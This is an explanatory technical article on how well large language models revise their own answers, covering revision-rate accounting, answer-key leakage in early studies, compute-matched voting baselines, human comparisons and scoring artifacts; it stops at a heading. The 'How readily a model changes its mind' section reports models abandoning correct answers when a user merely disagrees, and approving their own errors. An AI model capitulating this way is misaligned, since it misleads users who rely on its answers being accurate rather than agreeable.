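# Self-correction and external correction in large language models

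## The two kinds of correction and how they are measured

A large language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, having learned from a very large body of text which tokens tend to follow which. These models solve mathematics problems, answer factual questions and write software, but they make mistakes at all of these tasks. Since about 2022, researchers have tried to fix those mistakes by having a model go over its answer again before anyone uses it. In self-correction, the model works only from the question and its own earlier text. In external correction, it also receives new information from outside, often a message from a second, stronger model. The evidence is mixed on the common belief that capable models can correct themselves and weaker models need external correction, and a good part of the disagreement comes from differences in how researchers measure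 correction.

A model is asked how many people can sit in a hall with 18 rows of 24 seats if 37 seats are out of use. It multiplies 18 by 24, gets 422, subtracts 37 and answers 385. The product should be 432 and the answer 395. The user then sends a reflection prompt, which is an instruction to review the answer and correct any mistakes. The model splits the product into 18 × 20 = 360 and 18 × 4 = 72, adds them to get 432, and answers 395. Alternatively, the user pastes in a stronger model's working instead of the reflection prompt. This working contains the same split and ends in 395. The first model reads it, discards 422 and answers 395.

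In the first route, self-correction, a model revises its own answer with no new information from outside. Many papers call this "intrinsic self-correction", because others also use "self-correction" for revision with search engines or calculators. In the second route, external correction, a model revises its answer after receiving information it did not produce. The model that supplies the message is the sender, and the model that revises is the receiver. Both routes end in the correct product, 395, but they support different conclusions. Self-correction shows that the model could find the product unaided, whereas after external correction the receiver may have checked the sender's arithmetic or just copied the answer from the last line of the message.

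### What an outside source can supply

An outside source need not be a model, and it need not hand over a full solution. For the hall problem it could supply any of these:

- a verdict (385 is wrong)
- the error's location (the slip is in the multiplication)
- a bare answer (395)
- a reasoned answer (the split product, the subtraction and the result)
- a tool's output (a calculator returns 432 for 18 × 24)

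Different forms of feedback leave the model very different amounts of work, so it matters which one an experiment used. *Try Again, Don't Look Back* (Verma, 2026) separated several ingredients of feedback on programming tasks. When a program failed its tests, the model retried under one of three conditions. In the first, it saw the failed program and a bare notice that it was incorrect. In the second, it saw the program with the failing input, the expected value and the observed value. In the third, it saw all of that and an instruction to diagnose the failure in prose before rewriting. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) isolated the effect of knowing where the error is by having models try to repair their wrong solutions to arithmetic word problems with and without being told which step was faulty.

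A verdict is in one respect the largest item on the list, though it looks like the smallest, because a model that is told "wrong" only when it is wrong never has a reason to abandon a right answer. On questions with four options, a program that knows nothing about the subject will get every question right by its fourth try if it guesses, crosses off each rejected answer and stops when told "right".

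Corrections also differ in whose answer is being revised. *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026) distinguishes self-revision from peer-revision, where the draft comes from another annotator of the same type, and from cross-agent revision, where people revise models' drafts and models revise people's. Cross-agent revision can test whether models revise badly because their first drafts are poor or because the act of revising is at fault, since a better draft from elsewhere should help only in the first case.

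*When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field's early work, describes the usual procedure in three stages. A model writes an initial response, a feedback step produces a criticism of it, and a refinement step writes a new answer from the question, the old answer and the criticism. One model can do all three jobs, or several can share them. Some procedures skip the criticism. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) uses the two-stage form for word games and the three-stage form for complex open-ended reasoning, where a written criticism may identify specific gaps.

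Dividing the process this way let Kamoi and colleagues identify where it failed. Researchers widely agreed that models could refine an answer well when given reliable feedback. But no one had convincingly shown a model producing such feedback on its own work from a prompt alone, except on a few tasks where checking is much easier than answering. For example, a model that has listed politicians born in New York can check each name separately, which is easier than answering the original question. This finding describes models from 2024 and earlier and is now out of date, but the survey's criticisms of experimental design have held up better.

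### Four outcomes and a break-even point

Grading each answer before and after revision puts every question into one of four groups: right both times, right then wrong, wrong then right, or wrong both times. Only the two middle groups change the score. The beneficial revision rate, *b*, is the share of initially wrong answers that become right. The harmful revision rate, *h*, is the share of initially right answers that become wrong. In the hall problem, a model that first gives the correct answer, 395, and then changes it to 385 counts toward *h*.

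Let *A* be the starting accuracy, written as a fraction. A share *A* of the questions begins right, and revision leaves 1 − *h* of that share intact. A share 1 − *A* begins wrong, and revision repairs a fraction *b* of it. So

new accuracy = *A*(1 − *h*) + (1 − *A*)*b*.

Subtracting *A* gives the change, (1 − *A*)*b* − *Ah*. The first term counts repairs and the second counts damage, each as a share of all questions. Revision helps only when the first is larger, which is to say when

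*b*/*h* > *A*/(1 − *A*).

The equation is an accounting identity, so it holds exactly on any set of questions marked twice by the same rule. Liu and Meng, in *Self-Correction as Feedback Control* (April 2026), propose the inequality as a rule for deciding whether to let a model revise. Reitich, in *Correction and Corruption* (2026), independently derived the same identity and boundary.

Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 80 right. After a reflection prompt, it fixes 5 of its 20 wrong answers and breaks 6 of its 80 right ones. The beneficial rate *b* is 25 percent and the harmful rate *h* is 7.5 percent, so the model is about 3.3 times as likely to fix a wrong answer as to break a right one. Accuracy still falls to 79 percent, because at a starting accuracy of 80 percent, *b*/*h* must exceed 4 for accuracy to improve. With the same two rates, a model that starts at 50 percent would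 improve to 58.75 percent.

The required ratio rises steeply as starting accuracy increases, from 3 at 75 percent to 9 at 90 percent and 19 at 95 percent. Since *b* cannot exceed 1, a model that starts at 95 percent and spoils more than one in nineteen of its right answers will lose accuracy even if it repairs every mistake. This counts against the belief that capable models are the best suited to self-correction, because a more capable model starts with more right answers to spoil.

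*When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026) reports counts from open-weight models, whose internal numbers anyone can download. GSM8K is a set of grade-school arithmetic word problems, and BoolQ is a set of yes/no questions, each about a passage.

| Model and task | Right, still right | Right, now wrong | Wrong, now right | Wrong, still wrong | Starting accuracy | *b* | *h* | Change (points) |
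|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 186 | 44 | 381 | 708 | 17.4% | 35.0% | 19.1% | +25.5 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, BoolQ | 2,762 | 159 | 122 | 227 | 89.3% | 35.0% | 5.4% | −1.1 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B, BoolQ | 2,767 | 40 | 96 | 367 | 85.8% | 20.7% | 1.4% | +1.7 |

The two Llama models corrected the same share of their errors. The smaller one changed right answers to wrong ones more than three times as often, yet its accuracy rose 25.5 points while the larger one's fell by a point. This happened because the smaller model started with lower accuracy, so it had more errors to correct and fewer right answers to lose. Olmo started with high accuracy and corrected the smallest share of its errors, but its accuracy still rose because it rarely changed a right answer to a wrong one.

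The 17.4 percent in the first row looks suspiciously low, though. *Sample More, Reflect Less* (Mirzaei, 2026) reports about 70 percent from single attempts at a sample of the same word problems, using a different model less than a fifth the size of Llama-3.1-8B (1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model). Llama's low first-pass score probably reflects a prompt or answer format that gave the model little room to work through the problems. If so, part of the 25.5-point gain comes from the second pass doing what the first should have done.

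Totals alone don't determine *b* and *h*. Huang and colleagues reported that GPT-4 fell from 191 right answers to 183 on 200 problems, but as Reitich points out, the number of repairs could have been anything from zero to nine. An unchanged total is no easier to interpret. In one of Zhang's runs, OLMo-3-7B had 533 right answers out of 1,319 both before and after revision, and no answer flipped in either direction. The procedure asked the model to write either "keep" or "change". The model wrote "keep" 869 times, and the software entered "keep" by default in another 432 cases, so about a third of the apparent stability came from the software.

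### Repeated rounds

If one round of revision helps, why not run ten? Assume that *b* and *h* stay the same from round to round, and write *A*ₜ for the accuracy after round *t*. Then

*A*ₜ₊₁ = *A*ₜ(1 − *h*) + (1 − *A*ₜ)*b*.

Now look for the accuracy *A*\* at which another round changes nothing. At that point damage and repair balance, so *A*\**h* = (1 − *A*\*)*b*, and solving for *A*\* gives

*A*\* = *b*/(*b* + *h*).

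Each round multiplies the gap between the model's accuracy and *A*\* by 1 − *b* − *h*, so accuracy approaches *A*\* regardless of where it starts. With the rates from the example, *A*\* is 0.25/0.325, or 76.9 percent. The model that began at 80 percent falls to 79, then 78.3, then 77.9. The one that began at 50 rises to 58.8, then 64.7, and continues toward 76.9.

*A*\* is the break-even point in another form, since *b*/*h* > *A*/(1 − *A*) is the same condition as *A* < *b*/(*b* + *h*). So if the rates are constant and *b* + *h* is below 1, a model that loses accuracy in the first round will keep losing it in later rounds.

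Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) derived and tested this curve in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*. They ran eight models, including GPT-4 Turbo, through five rounds of revision on eight datasets. They estimated the two rates from a single round, and the curve predicted from them closely matched the measured one. For Llama3-8B, they also set the first answers so that accuracy began at 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100 percent, and it converged to the same value each time. They call this value an upper bound, which is correct only for a model that starts below it, since accuracy that starts higher falls to that value.

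The test favored constant rates in one respect: in each round the model saw only its latest answer and not its earlier ones, so no accumulated history could alter its behavior. A more general reason to expect the rates to drift is that some errors are harder to correct than others. Suppose the model always corrects 5 of its 20 wrong answers and can never correct the other 15. In the first round, *b* is 25 percent. In the second, the model still can't correct those 15, so any further corrections must be to answers that the first round made wrong.

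Reitich measured a related effect on computer-generated arithmetic problems with five levels of nesting, where one model re-solved each problem after reading another's worked solution. A single pair of rates predicted the final accuracy to within a point on average when the mix of levels stayed the same. When the test set contained only one level, the average error grew to 7.1 points, and using separate rates for each level reduced it to 3.8. The constant-rate curve is a reasonable first estimate for a few rounds on one kind of question, but it predicts poorly when the kind of question changes.

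### What a fair test needs

If *h* is zero, the formula gives *A*\* = 1 for any *b* above zero. Accuracy after *t* rounds is then 1 − (1 − *b*)ᵗ(1 − *A*₀), which rises toward 100 percent even when *b* is small. Yang and colleagues confirmed this by stopping revision as soon as an answer was right. Stopping then requires an oracle label, which is knowledge from the answer key of whether an answer is correct.

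Some prominent early results depended on such labels. Kamoi and colleagues found that one method, RCI prompting, used the key to leave right answers alone, which rules out harmful revisions by construction. Reflexion, in which a model writes notes on its failures and tries again, compared answers with the key to generate its feedback. Nobody who needs the answer has the key. (A programmer with a set of tests is better placed, because the tests are still there when the model is in use. That is external correction with a tool.)

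The same survey criticizes studies that compare revisions with needlessly weak first answers. In some tasks, Self-Refine, an early method of repeated self-criticism, gave the model mismatched instructions or examples for its first attempt and proper ones for the revision. Studies of harmful text often didn't ask for harmless text until the revision. Other studies let the model use a search engine only when revising. In all of these, the revision gets credit for information or instructions that the first attempt could have had.

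Even if an experiment avoids all these problems, accuracy may rise for reasons other than reflection. Models usually pick their words partly at random, so a second attempt at the hall problem can come out right by chance. Researchers can control for this by resampling, which means asking the same question again without showing the model its first answer.

Verma's programming experiment shows how much the control can matter. A model with 1.5 billion parameters solved 56.6 percent of the tasks on its first try. With up to eight retries, each showing it the failed program and the test output, it reached 68.8 percent, a gain of 12.2 points. But with up to eight blind retries it reached 74.9 percent while writing about half as much text, so the retries with feedback did 6.1 points worse than the control. For a model with 7 billion parameters, the two methods scored about the same, at 81.0 and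 82.0 percent. Every arm stopped once a program passed, so even the blind retries relied on the tests that set the final score. The absolute figures are therefore too high for anyone without tests, but the comparison between the arms is still valid.

When no test can show when to stop sampling, the samples must be reduced to one answer some other way. Majority voting, also called self-consistency, picks the most common answer. If a model gets a question right 70 percent of the time and its attempts are independent, at least two out of three attempts will be right 78.4 percent of the time. But if each attempt is right only 40 percent of the time and the wrong attempts all give the same answer, voting over three attempts lowers accuracy to 35.2 percent. Voting also requires answers that can match exactly, so it works for arithmetic but not for essays. For essays, Kamoi and colleagues suggest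 a baseline that generates several responses and ranks them.

Self-correction has to be compared with methods that use the same amount of computation. Three rounds of Self-Refine take seven calls to the model: one answer, three criticisms and three rewrites. Those calls could instead generate several independent answers, with the final one chosen by vote. Mirzaei counted every token each method generated and compared the method with majority voting using the same number of tokens. The tests used 150 questions from each of two mathematics benchmarks, GSM8K and the harder MATH-500, and all the models came from the Qwen2.5 family.

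| Model size and test | Single attempt | Self-Refine | Majority voting at Self-Refine's cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, GSM8K | 72.0% | 72.0% | 78.3% |
| 1.5B, MATH-500 | 47.3% | 47.3% | 53.6% |
| 3B, GSM8K | 83.3% | 83.3% | 88.1% |
| 3B, MATH-500 | 61.3% | 58.7% | 63.7% |
| 7B, GSM8K | 88.7% | 88.7% | 92.3% |
| 7B, MATH-500 | 66.7% | 66.7% | 73.0% |

In five of the six rows, three rounds of self-criticism with Self-Refine produced the same score as a single attempt. Self-Refine scored below voting with the same number of generated tokens in all six rows, and in three of them (3B on GSM8K and both 7B rows) the difference remained statistically significant after correction for testing many methods at once. Across all seven methods and 36 comparisons, Mirzaei found none that reliably beat voting. These models are small by the standards of late 2026, and the samples are too small to detect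 differences of less than about five points. Counting only generated tokens also favors revision, because it leaves out the earlier text that a model must reread to revise.

Evaluators also have to check that the method ran. With the 1.5B model, Reflexion as originally described never retried, because the model judged its own answer correct on every question in both benchmarks. The method therefore amounted to a single attempt.

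Unequal compute can also bias a comparison against self-correction. In *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back* (2026), a vote over 64 samples raised Qwen3-8B's average score from 50.0 to 52.2, while one round of self-reflection raised it to 50.1. The vote used far more compute, so these scores don't show which method is better at equal compute.

Studies of external correction should also report what the sender scores alone. In one of Reitich's experiments, a Mistral model solved 34.6 percent of 500 arithmetic problems unaided and 85.2 percent after reading worked solutions by Llama 3.2, a gain of 50.6 points. But Llama 3.2 had scored 83.8 percent by itself, so a user who already had its solutions could have used its answers directly and scored 1.4 points lower.

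## What happens when a model is asked to reconsider its answer

*Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) introduced the best-known form of the loop, in which one model writes an answer, criticizes it and rewrites it. The criticism prompt includes examples that name a specific fault and propose a fix. Each rewrite prompt contains the question and all the earlier answers and criticisms. The loop stops when the criticism lists no remaining faults, or after four rounds.

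The model's parameters stay the same when it is asked to reconsider. Its second answer can differ from the first only because its input now contains more text, or because it picks its words partly at random.

*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model. Christina needs 0.75 gift bags per invited guest, because a quarter of the guests won't come. She invites 16 friends, and each bag costs $2. GPT-3.5 removed the absent quarter and then multiplied the remaining 12 guests by 0.75, which subtracted the absentees twice and gave $18. When prompted to find problems with its answer, it reached the correct total of $24 for 12 bags. But it wrongly identified the error as the figure of 0.75 bags per invited guest, which came from the question.

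Correct revisions fairly often follow faulty criticism. Madaan and colleagues read 70 mathematics and programming cases by hand, half of them successes and half failures. In a third of the successes, the criticism was partly incorrect. Among the failures, 61 percent followed criticism that proposed an unsuitable fix and 33 percent followed criticism that put the error in the wrong place. The remaining 6 percent came from a bad rewrite after good criticism.

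### The gains of 2023 and the answer key

Self-Refine raised scores by about 20 points on average across seven tasks with GPT-3.5, ChatGPT and GPT-4. The largest gains came on tasks where people or GPT-4 chose the better of two texts. For dialogue, judges preferred GPT-4's refined reply 74.6 percent of the time and its first reply 25.4 percent. The reported gain of 49.2 points is the difference between those shares, so it isn't comparable with a rise in the number of problems solved.

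On mathematics, the only one of the seven tasks with a single right answer, the gains were 0, 0.2 and 0.2 points. ChatGPT's feedback amounted to "everything looks good" in 94 percent of the mathematics cases, although about a quarter of its answers were wrong. Even if every complaint it made was about a wrong answer, it approved at least three-quarters of the wrong answers. The gain rose to 5 points or more when an outside source identified the wrong answers.

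*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) added an evaluator and a memory to the loop. The model attempts a task and the evaluator scores the attempt. After a failure, the model writes a note on what went wrong, and it reads its last few notes before trying again. With this method, a model completed 130 of 134 household tasks in a text-based game. Accuracy rose by 20 points on HotPotQA, whose questions require facts from several Wikipedia articles. On the programming tasks in HumanEval, the method scored 91 percent, compared with 80 percent for GPT-4.

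On HotPotQA, the evaluator compared each answer with the answer key, and the model retried only the questions it had answered incorrectly. Written reflections may still have helped, since adding one raised accuracy by another 8 points when the model could already see its last attempt. The test covered only 100 questions. This is some evidence that a model can improve its answers when told they are wrong, but it doesn't show that the model can find the errors itself.

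Huang and colleagues ran the self-correction loop with and without the answer key on GSM8K, HotPotQA without access to Wikipedia, and CommonSenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday situations. When they used the key, the loop stopped as soon as an answer was right; otherwise, the model had to decide whether to keep its answer. They tested GPT-3.5 on the full GSM8K and CommonSenseQA sets and the other models on 200 questions from each. The HotPotQA set had 100 questions.

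| Model and test | First answer | With the key | No key, one round | No key, two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9% | 84.3% | 75.1% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 89.7% | 38.1% | 41.8% |
| GPT-3.5, HotPotQA | 26.0% | 29.0% | 25.0% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 97.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 85.5% | 79.5% | 80.0% |
| GPT-4, HotPotQA | 49.0% | 59.0% | 49.0% | 43.0% |
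| GPT-4-Turbo, GSM8K | 91.5% | – | 88.0% | 90.0% |
| Llama-2-70B, GSM8K | 62.0% | – | 43.5% | 36.5% |

Every gain disappeared when the answer key was removed. Guessing could explain most of the largest gain, GPT-3.5's rise from 75.8 to 89.7 percent on CommonSenseQA. Each question has five options, so a program that rules out each rejected answer and guesses among the rest, up to twice, would correct half of the wrong answers on average and raise the score to 87.9 percent.

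Some of these losses are stronger evidence than others. Llama-2's collapse is far too large to be chance. GPT-4-Turbo's decline on GSM8K depended on the wording of the reflection prompt, and with the gentlest of three wordings it was half a percentage point, or one question out of 200. Some of the prompts were also leading, such as "Find problems with your answer", which implies that there are some. Huang and colleagues tried more neutral prompts on GPT-4-Turbo and Llama-2, including one in which they told the model its answer might be right or wrong, but none produced a gain on GSM8K.

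They also tested a task on which Self-Refine had succeeded, writing a passage that includes 20 to 30 given words. Self-Refine had raised the share of words used from 44 to 67 percent, but its first prompt had not clearly told the model to use all of them. With that instruction added, the model used 81.8 percent of the words in a single attempt, and applying Self-Refine afterwards lowered the share to 75.1 percent.

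They compared majority voting with debate, a method related to the reflection loop. In their debate setup, three copies of GPT-3.5 read and criticize one another's answers. On GSM8K, debate scored 83.2 percent with six responses and 83.0 percent with nine, while voting over the same numbers of independent answers scored 85.3 and 88.2 percent. Mirzaei's comparison of Self-Refine with voting, at equal numbers of generated tokens, is better evidence about the reflection loop itself. Self-Refine also scored below voting.

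### How readily a model changes its mind

A self-correction loop without the answer key depends on the model's willingness to revise, which small changes in the request can greatly alter. *Are You Sure?* (Laban, Murakhovs'ka and colleagues, 2023) measured this willingness with the FlipFlop experiment, in which a simulated user asks a classification question, receives an answer, and challenges it without offering evidence. The experiment covered more than 67,000 conversations across ten models, seven tasks and five challenges. The models flipped 46 percent of their answers on average, and accuracy fell by 17 points. Random sampling can't explain the flips, because the models always chose their most probable next token.

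The models changed 23.5 percent of their answers and lost 7.2 points of accuracy when asked "Are you absolutely certain about that?" They changed 57.3 percent and lost 22.9 points when the user said "I don't think so, are you sure?" In the second prompt the user expresses disagreement, but the user did so whether the answer was right or wrong, so the disagreement was not evidence about the answer.

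All ten models changed a larger share of their wrong answers than of their right ones, so the changes were not arbitrary. GPT-4 changed 30.3 percent of its wrong answers and 10.4 percent of its right ones, so it corrected wrong answers at no more than 2.9 times the rate at which it abandoned right ones. At its average starting accuracy of 88.4 percent, it needed a ratio of about 7.6 to break even, and its accuracy fell by 6.4 points. The comparison is approximate because these figures are averages over several tasks.

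These models are now more than two years old. A prompt that lets a model approve its own answer can produce the opposite behavior. Zhan, Cui and Zhang (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Self-Correct in Medical Question Answering?*, asked GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini to review their reasoning on medical questions. A model could approve its answer or write a new one, up to ten times. GPT-4o approved its first answer in more than 85 percent of cases on every test.

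| Test | Questions | GPT-4o before and after | GPT-4o-mini before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA (US licensing exams) | 1,273 | 87.8% → 88.8% | 74.8% → 76.0% |
| HeadQA (Spanish specialist exams) | 244 | 91.4% → 90.6% | 79.1% → 79.1% |
| PubMedQA (research abstracts) | 500 | 70.8% → 69.0% | 71.6% → 69.6% |

None of these changes is larger than two points, and GPT-4o's loss on HeadQA comes to two questions. The models' approvals of their own answers are more informative. On PubMedQA, GPT-4o got 29 percent of the questions wrong but revised fewer than 15 percent of its answers, so it must have approved nearly half of its errors on first review, and probably more. GPT-4o-mini revised more often, and its accuracy on MedQA rose and fell from round to round.

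Whether a model keeps its first answer seems to depend largely on its confidence in that answer. *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?* (2026), a philosophy paper, discusses experiments that measured confidence by the probability a model gave to the words of its answer. Contrary advice easily changed answers below a sharp confidence threshold, but models resisted it above that threshold. Showing a model its own earlier answer also raised its confidence in that answer, which would help explain why GPT-4o so rarely objected to its own reasoning.

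### People and models given the same second chance

Comparing models with people can show whether a second look is useless on a given task or whether models use it poorly. In *Reflection or Re-Generation?*, Tao, Friedland and two colleagues at Amazon gave human annotators and five models the same instructions. Each answered a question, then saw the question and that answer again, with no other information, and chose whether to keep the answer.

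The study used three tasks:

- rating 908 film reviews from 1 to 10 by how positive they were, scored by mean squared error (the average squared distance from the reviewer's own rating)
- matching 709 answers to mathematics questions, some of them wrong, with whichever of four rationales would lead to that answer
- answering 250 free-form questions about the order of events, with a language model judging the answers

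| | Film ratings (error, lower is better) | Matching rationales (accuracy) | Order of events (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Large | 1.764 → 1.855 | 75.0% → 74.3% | 45.6% → 46.4% |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 2.011 → 2.242 | 77.6% → 77.5% | 49.2% → 48.4% |
| Claude-3.5 | 1.594 → 2.058 | 82.9% → 81.5% | 53.6% → 54.8% |
| GPT-4o | 1.760 → 2.021 | 80.1% → 78.7% | 52.8% → 52.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.786 → 1.937 | 94.8% → 95.3% | 53.6% → 52.0% |
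| People (average) | 2.431 → 1.997 | 83.0% → 88.0% | 38.2% → 40.0% |

People improved on all three tasks, but no model did, and all five models got worse at rating films. People may have improved on films partly because they started out poorly. Even after revising, the average person had a larger error than four of the five models had on their first try. Matching rationales gives a fairer comparison because people and Claude-3.5 both began at about 83 percent. People gained 5 points on that task, while Claude lost 1.4.

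As a control, the researchers ran each model ten times with reflection and ten times with resampling. On film ratings, all five models did significantly worse with reflection. On rationales, four showed no significant difference and Claude-3.5 did worse. On the order of events, Claude-3.5 did significantly better with reflection, at 54.8 percent against 53.0. The researchers write that no such gain occurred, but their results table shows one. The ten runs all used the same 250 questions, so the gain might not carry over to other questions. The researchers ran this control only on the models, so the study doesn't show how much people would have gained from simply answering again.

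The prompt may have made the models look worse than they are. The researchers presented the earlier answer as another annotator's, even when it was the model's own, and told the model to agree or disagree. When they instead told each model to revise a film rating only if it could identify a specific error, the models revised much less often, and their accuracy still fell, but by less.

Poor first drafts don't explain the failure, because people who revised models' answers made nearly every set better or left it no worse. Models almost always made one another's film ratings worse. They improved people's film ratings, but those had larger errors to begin with, so shifting them toward the model's usual ratings would have helped even if the model had identified no particular mistake.

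The researchers present these results as changes in information. For each question they run the model ten times before revision and ten times after, and count how often it gives the right answer. If *p*₁ is the share of right answers before and *p*₂ the share after, then

information gain = log₂ *p*₂ − log₂ *p*₁.

A question that goes from eight right answers in ten to four in ten has a gain of −1 bit. For film ratings, the researchers use half the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of the old error to the new error, which gives about −0.18 bits for Claude-3.5. They acknowledge that the measure only restates accuracy and error on a common scale and isn't independent evidence. It also poorly matches the quantity they set out to estimate, because most of their measured gains are negative, but they define the gain as mutual information (the amount by which learning one thing reduces uncertainty about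 another), which can never be negative.

Their tests of the separate steps of revision give more evidence about the cause. On the rationale task, models revised wrong answers between 3 and 21 times as often as right ones, so they had some ability to detect their errors. On film ratings, the ratio was only 0.9 to 1.6. The researchers were struck that detection on the rationale task brought no gain in accuracy, but the break-even condition makes this less surprising. Suppose a model that starts at 80 percent accuracy revises wrong answers six times as often as right ones and corrects a third of the wrong answers it revises. Its beneficial rate is then only twice its harmful rate, and it needs to be four times as high to break even.

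In a further test on the same task, the researchers used the answer key to tell each model whether its answer was right, without revealing the correct option. All five models scored higher than with ordinary reflection, with gains ranging from 1.1 points (DeepSeek-R1) to 7.4 points (GPT-4o). Each model kept at least 97 percent of its right answers but fixed a much smaller share of its wrong ones. Guessing at random among the other three options would fix 33.3 percent of errors. DeepSeek-R1 fixed 41.3 percent, Claude-3.5 37.2 percent and GPT-4o 33.4 percent, while Mistral-Large and Llama-3.1-405B fixed only about 17 percent. Much of the benefit for those two models came from keeping their right answers.

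An appendix repeats the rationale test with two newer models, over five runs each. GPT-5-mini fell from 96.8 to 96.4 percent, which is within the variation between runs, and GPT-5.2 fell from 84.2 to 83.1 percent. Neither model improved, but this is one task with the same agree-or-disagree prompt, and both models are well behind the best of late 2026.

### Does reflection fail because it adds no information?

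*Reflection or Re-Generation?* also offers a general reason for these failures: without information from outside, a model cannot reduce its uncertainty about the answer. The reasoning rests on the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory. If *X* is evidence about some unknown *W*, and someone computes *Y* from *X* alone, then

*I*(*Y*; *W*) ≤ *I*(*X*; *W*),

where *I* stands for mutual information. Processing evidence can lose information about the unknown but never add any. A model produces its reflection *R* from the question *x*, its fixed parameters and some random choices. Once *x* is given, *R* therefore carries no further information about the right answer *W*, or *I*(*W*; *R* | *x*) = 0.

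The theorem is correct, but it doesn't rule out gains in accuracy from reflection. In the hall problem, the question fixes the answer at 395, so there is no uncertainty for reflection to remove. The model that answered 385 had all the information it needed but made a multiplication error. The theorem applies equally to the working a model writes before its first answer, and that working helps models solve arithmetic problems even though it adds no information.

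Information theory counts whatever an observer with unlimited computing power could deduce, and *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) attributes the apparent paradox to that assumption. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) defines information relative to what a limited observer can extract, so computation can create it. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) takes a compatible view, treating the theorem as a ceiling below which more computation can give better access to information already present.

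Huang, Block and colleagues (2024; a different Huang) tested whether models have such unused information in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*. Finding a model's most probable complete answer can be extremely hard, but computing the probability of an answer already written is easy. The researchers drew 50 answers to each question and kept the one to which the model itself gave the highest probability. Across seven models and six tasks, this often beat the usual method of choosing the most probable token at each step. The gain came from computation alone, since the method used no outside information. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* found that reflection prompts can also produce such gains on logic puzzles whose solutions are easy to check.

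The argument does hold when the question leaves the answer open. *Probe Before You Preach* (2026) applies it to diagnosing why a pupil got an algebra problem wrong. A pupil who says that 2² is 4 may be squaring or doubling, and thinking longer about that answer won't settle which, but asking for 3² will. Film ratings are partly open in the same way, because two reviewers could write much the same review and give 7 and 8. But even there the theorem only limits how good a rating can be. It doesn't predict that models will get worse, and the pull toward default ratings and the instruction to agree or disagree better explain why they did.

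Experiments have to settle what the theorem leaves open, and gains can be very small. *EDGE-GRPO* (2025) appended a reflection prompt to wrong answers and let the models continue. Most models then got fewer than 5 percent of those questions right. *Cognitive Mapping of Learning by Thinking Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) predicts that reflection without outside checks will help only to the extent that a model's criticism separates right answers from wrong ones. The results on the rationale task suggest that the model must also be able to find a better answer after spotting a bad one.

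### When a tidier answer counts as a correction

Some apparent corrections don't change the answer. Scoring programs usually look for the final answer in a set place, such as after a particular marker. Suppose a model works out that 395 people can sit in the hall but reaches its length limit before writing the marker. The program finds no answer and scores the attempt as wrong. After a reflection prompt, the model restates 395 in the right place, and the program counts this as a change from wrong to right.

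Chen, Qu and Wang (2026), in *The Calibration Floor*, separate such cases from real changes of answer. Their content change counts only questions where the program could read the answer both before and after revision. Then

change in accuracy = content change + right answers made readable − right answers made unreadable.

They applied this to 29 combinations of model and task, using Qwen3.5 models with 0.8 to 9 billion parameters and a Gemma model with 12 billion. The largest apparent gain was 14.5 points, for the 9-billion-parameter Qwen model on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects, but the content change was less than one point. For the Gemma model, revision appeared to add 0.5, 4 and 3 points on three tests, but the content change was zero on each.

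Formatting can also make revision look more harmful than it is. An early set of prompts left many revised answers cut short, and the 4-billion-parameter Qwen model appeared to lose 6.8 points on GSM8K. With clearer prompts and more room for its answers, it appeared to gain 1.0 point. Another test used a published reflection prompt that asks for the final answer between pairs of hash signs. Qwen models also use hash signs for headings, so the scoring program misread some answers and revision looked slightly harmful.

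When an unreadable answer becomes readable, its content may also have changed. To test for this, the researchers kept each model's written working unchanged and forced the model to finish with a valid option letter or number. In the eight combinations where unreadable first answers were most common, this closed a median of 71 percent of the gap between the apparent gain and the content change. The 14.5-point gain fell to 5.3 points. The researchers can't say whether the remaining gain comes from real corrections or is a side effect of asking the model to finish its answer again.

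Revision changed the smallest models' answers, mostly for the worse. In five of six tests with the 0.8- and 2-billion-parameter models, changes in content lowered scores by 2.3 to 5.3 points. Larger models rarely changed a readable answer on mathematics or multiple-choice questions, but the 4-billion-parameter model made a real gain of 3 points on TriviaQA, a set of short factual questions.

Zhang's study found a large gain for Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K, but the gain needs this kind of check before it can count as evidence of self-correction. Chen and colleagues also tested two much larger models, Tencent's Hy3 and Nvidia's Nemotron-3-Ultra, and found apparent gains of 8 to 27.5 points with a content change of zero in all five tests. But between 22 and 49 percent of those models' first answers were unreadable, and the content change excludes those questions, so it is unknown whether the models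 would have corrected real errors on them.

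## Finding, locating and repairing an error

Correction involves three steps: noticing that an answer is wrong, locating the mistake, and producing a better answer. In the hall problem, a model has to notice that 385 is wrong, trace the error to the product 422, and multiply again to get 432.

Noticing affects both revision rates, because a false alarm exposes a right answer to damage. Let *d* be the share of wrong answers that a model flags, and *r* the share of those that it then repairs. Let *f* be the share of right answers that it flags, and *s* the share of those that it then spoils. If the model leaves every unflagged answer alone, then

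*b* = *dr* and *h* = *fs*.

A model that flags 70 percent of its wrong answers and repairs half of those has a beneficial rate of 35 percent. If it also flags 20 percent of its right answers and changes a quarter of those to wrong ones, its harmful rate is 5 percent, and revision raises accuracy as long as starting accuracy is below 87.5 percent. Doubling the false alarm rate lowers that limit to 77.8 percent. Locating the error matters mainly because it affects the repair rate, *r*, since a model that redoes the wrong step keeps its mistake.

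### Locating the first mistake

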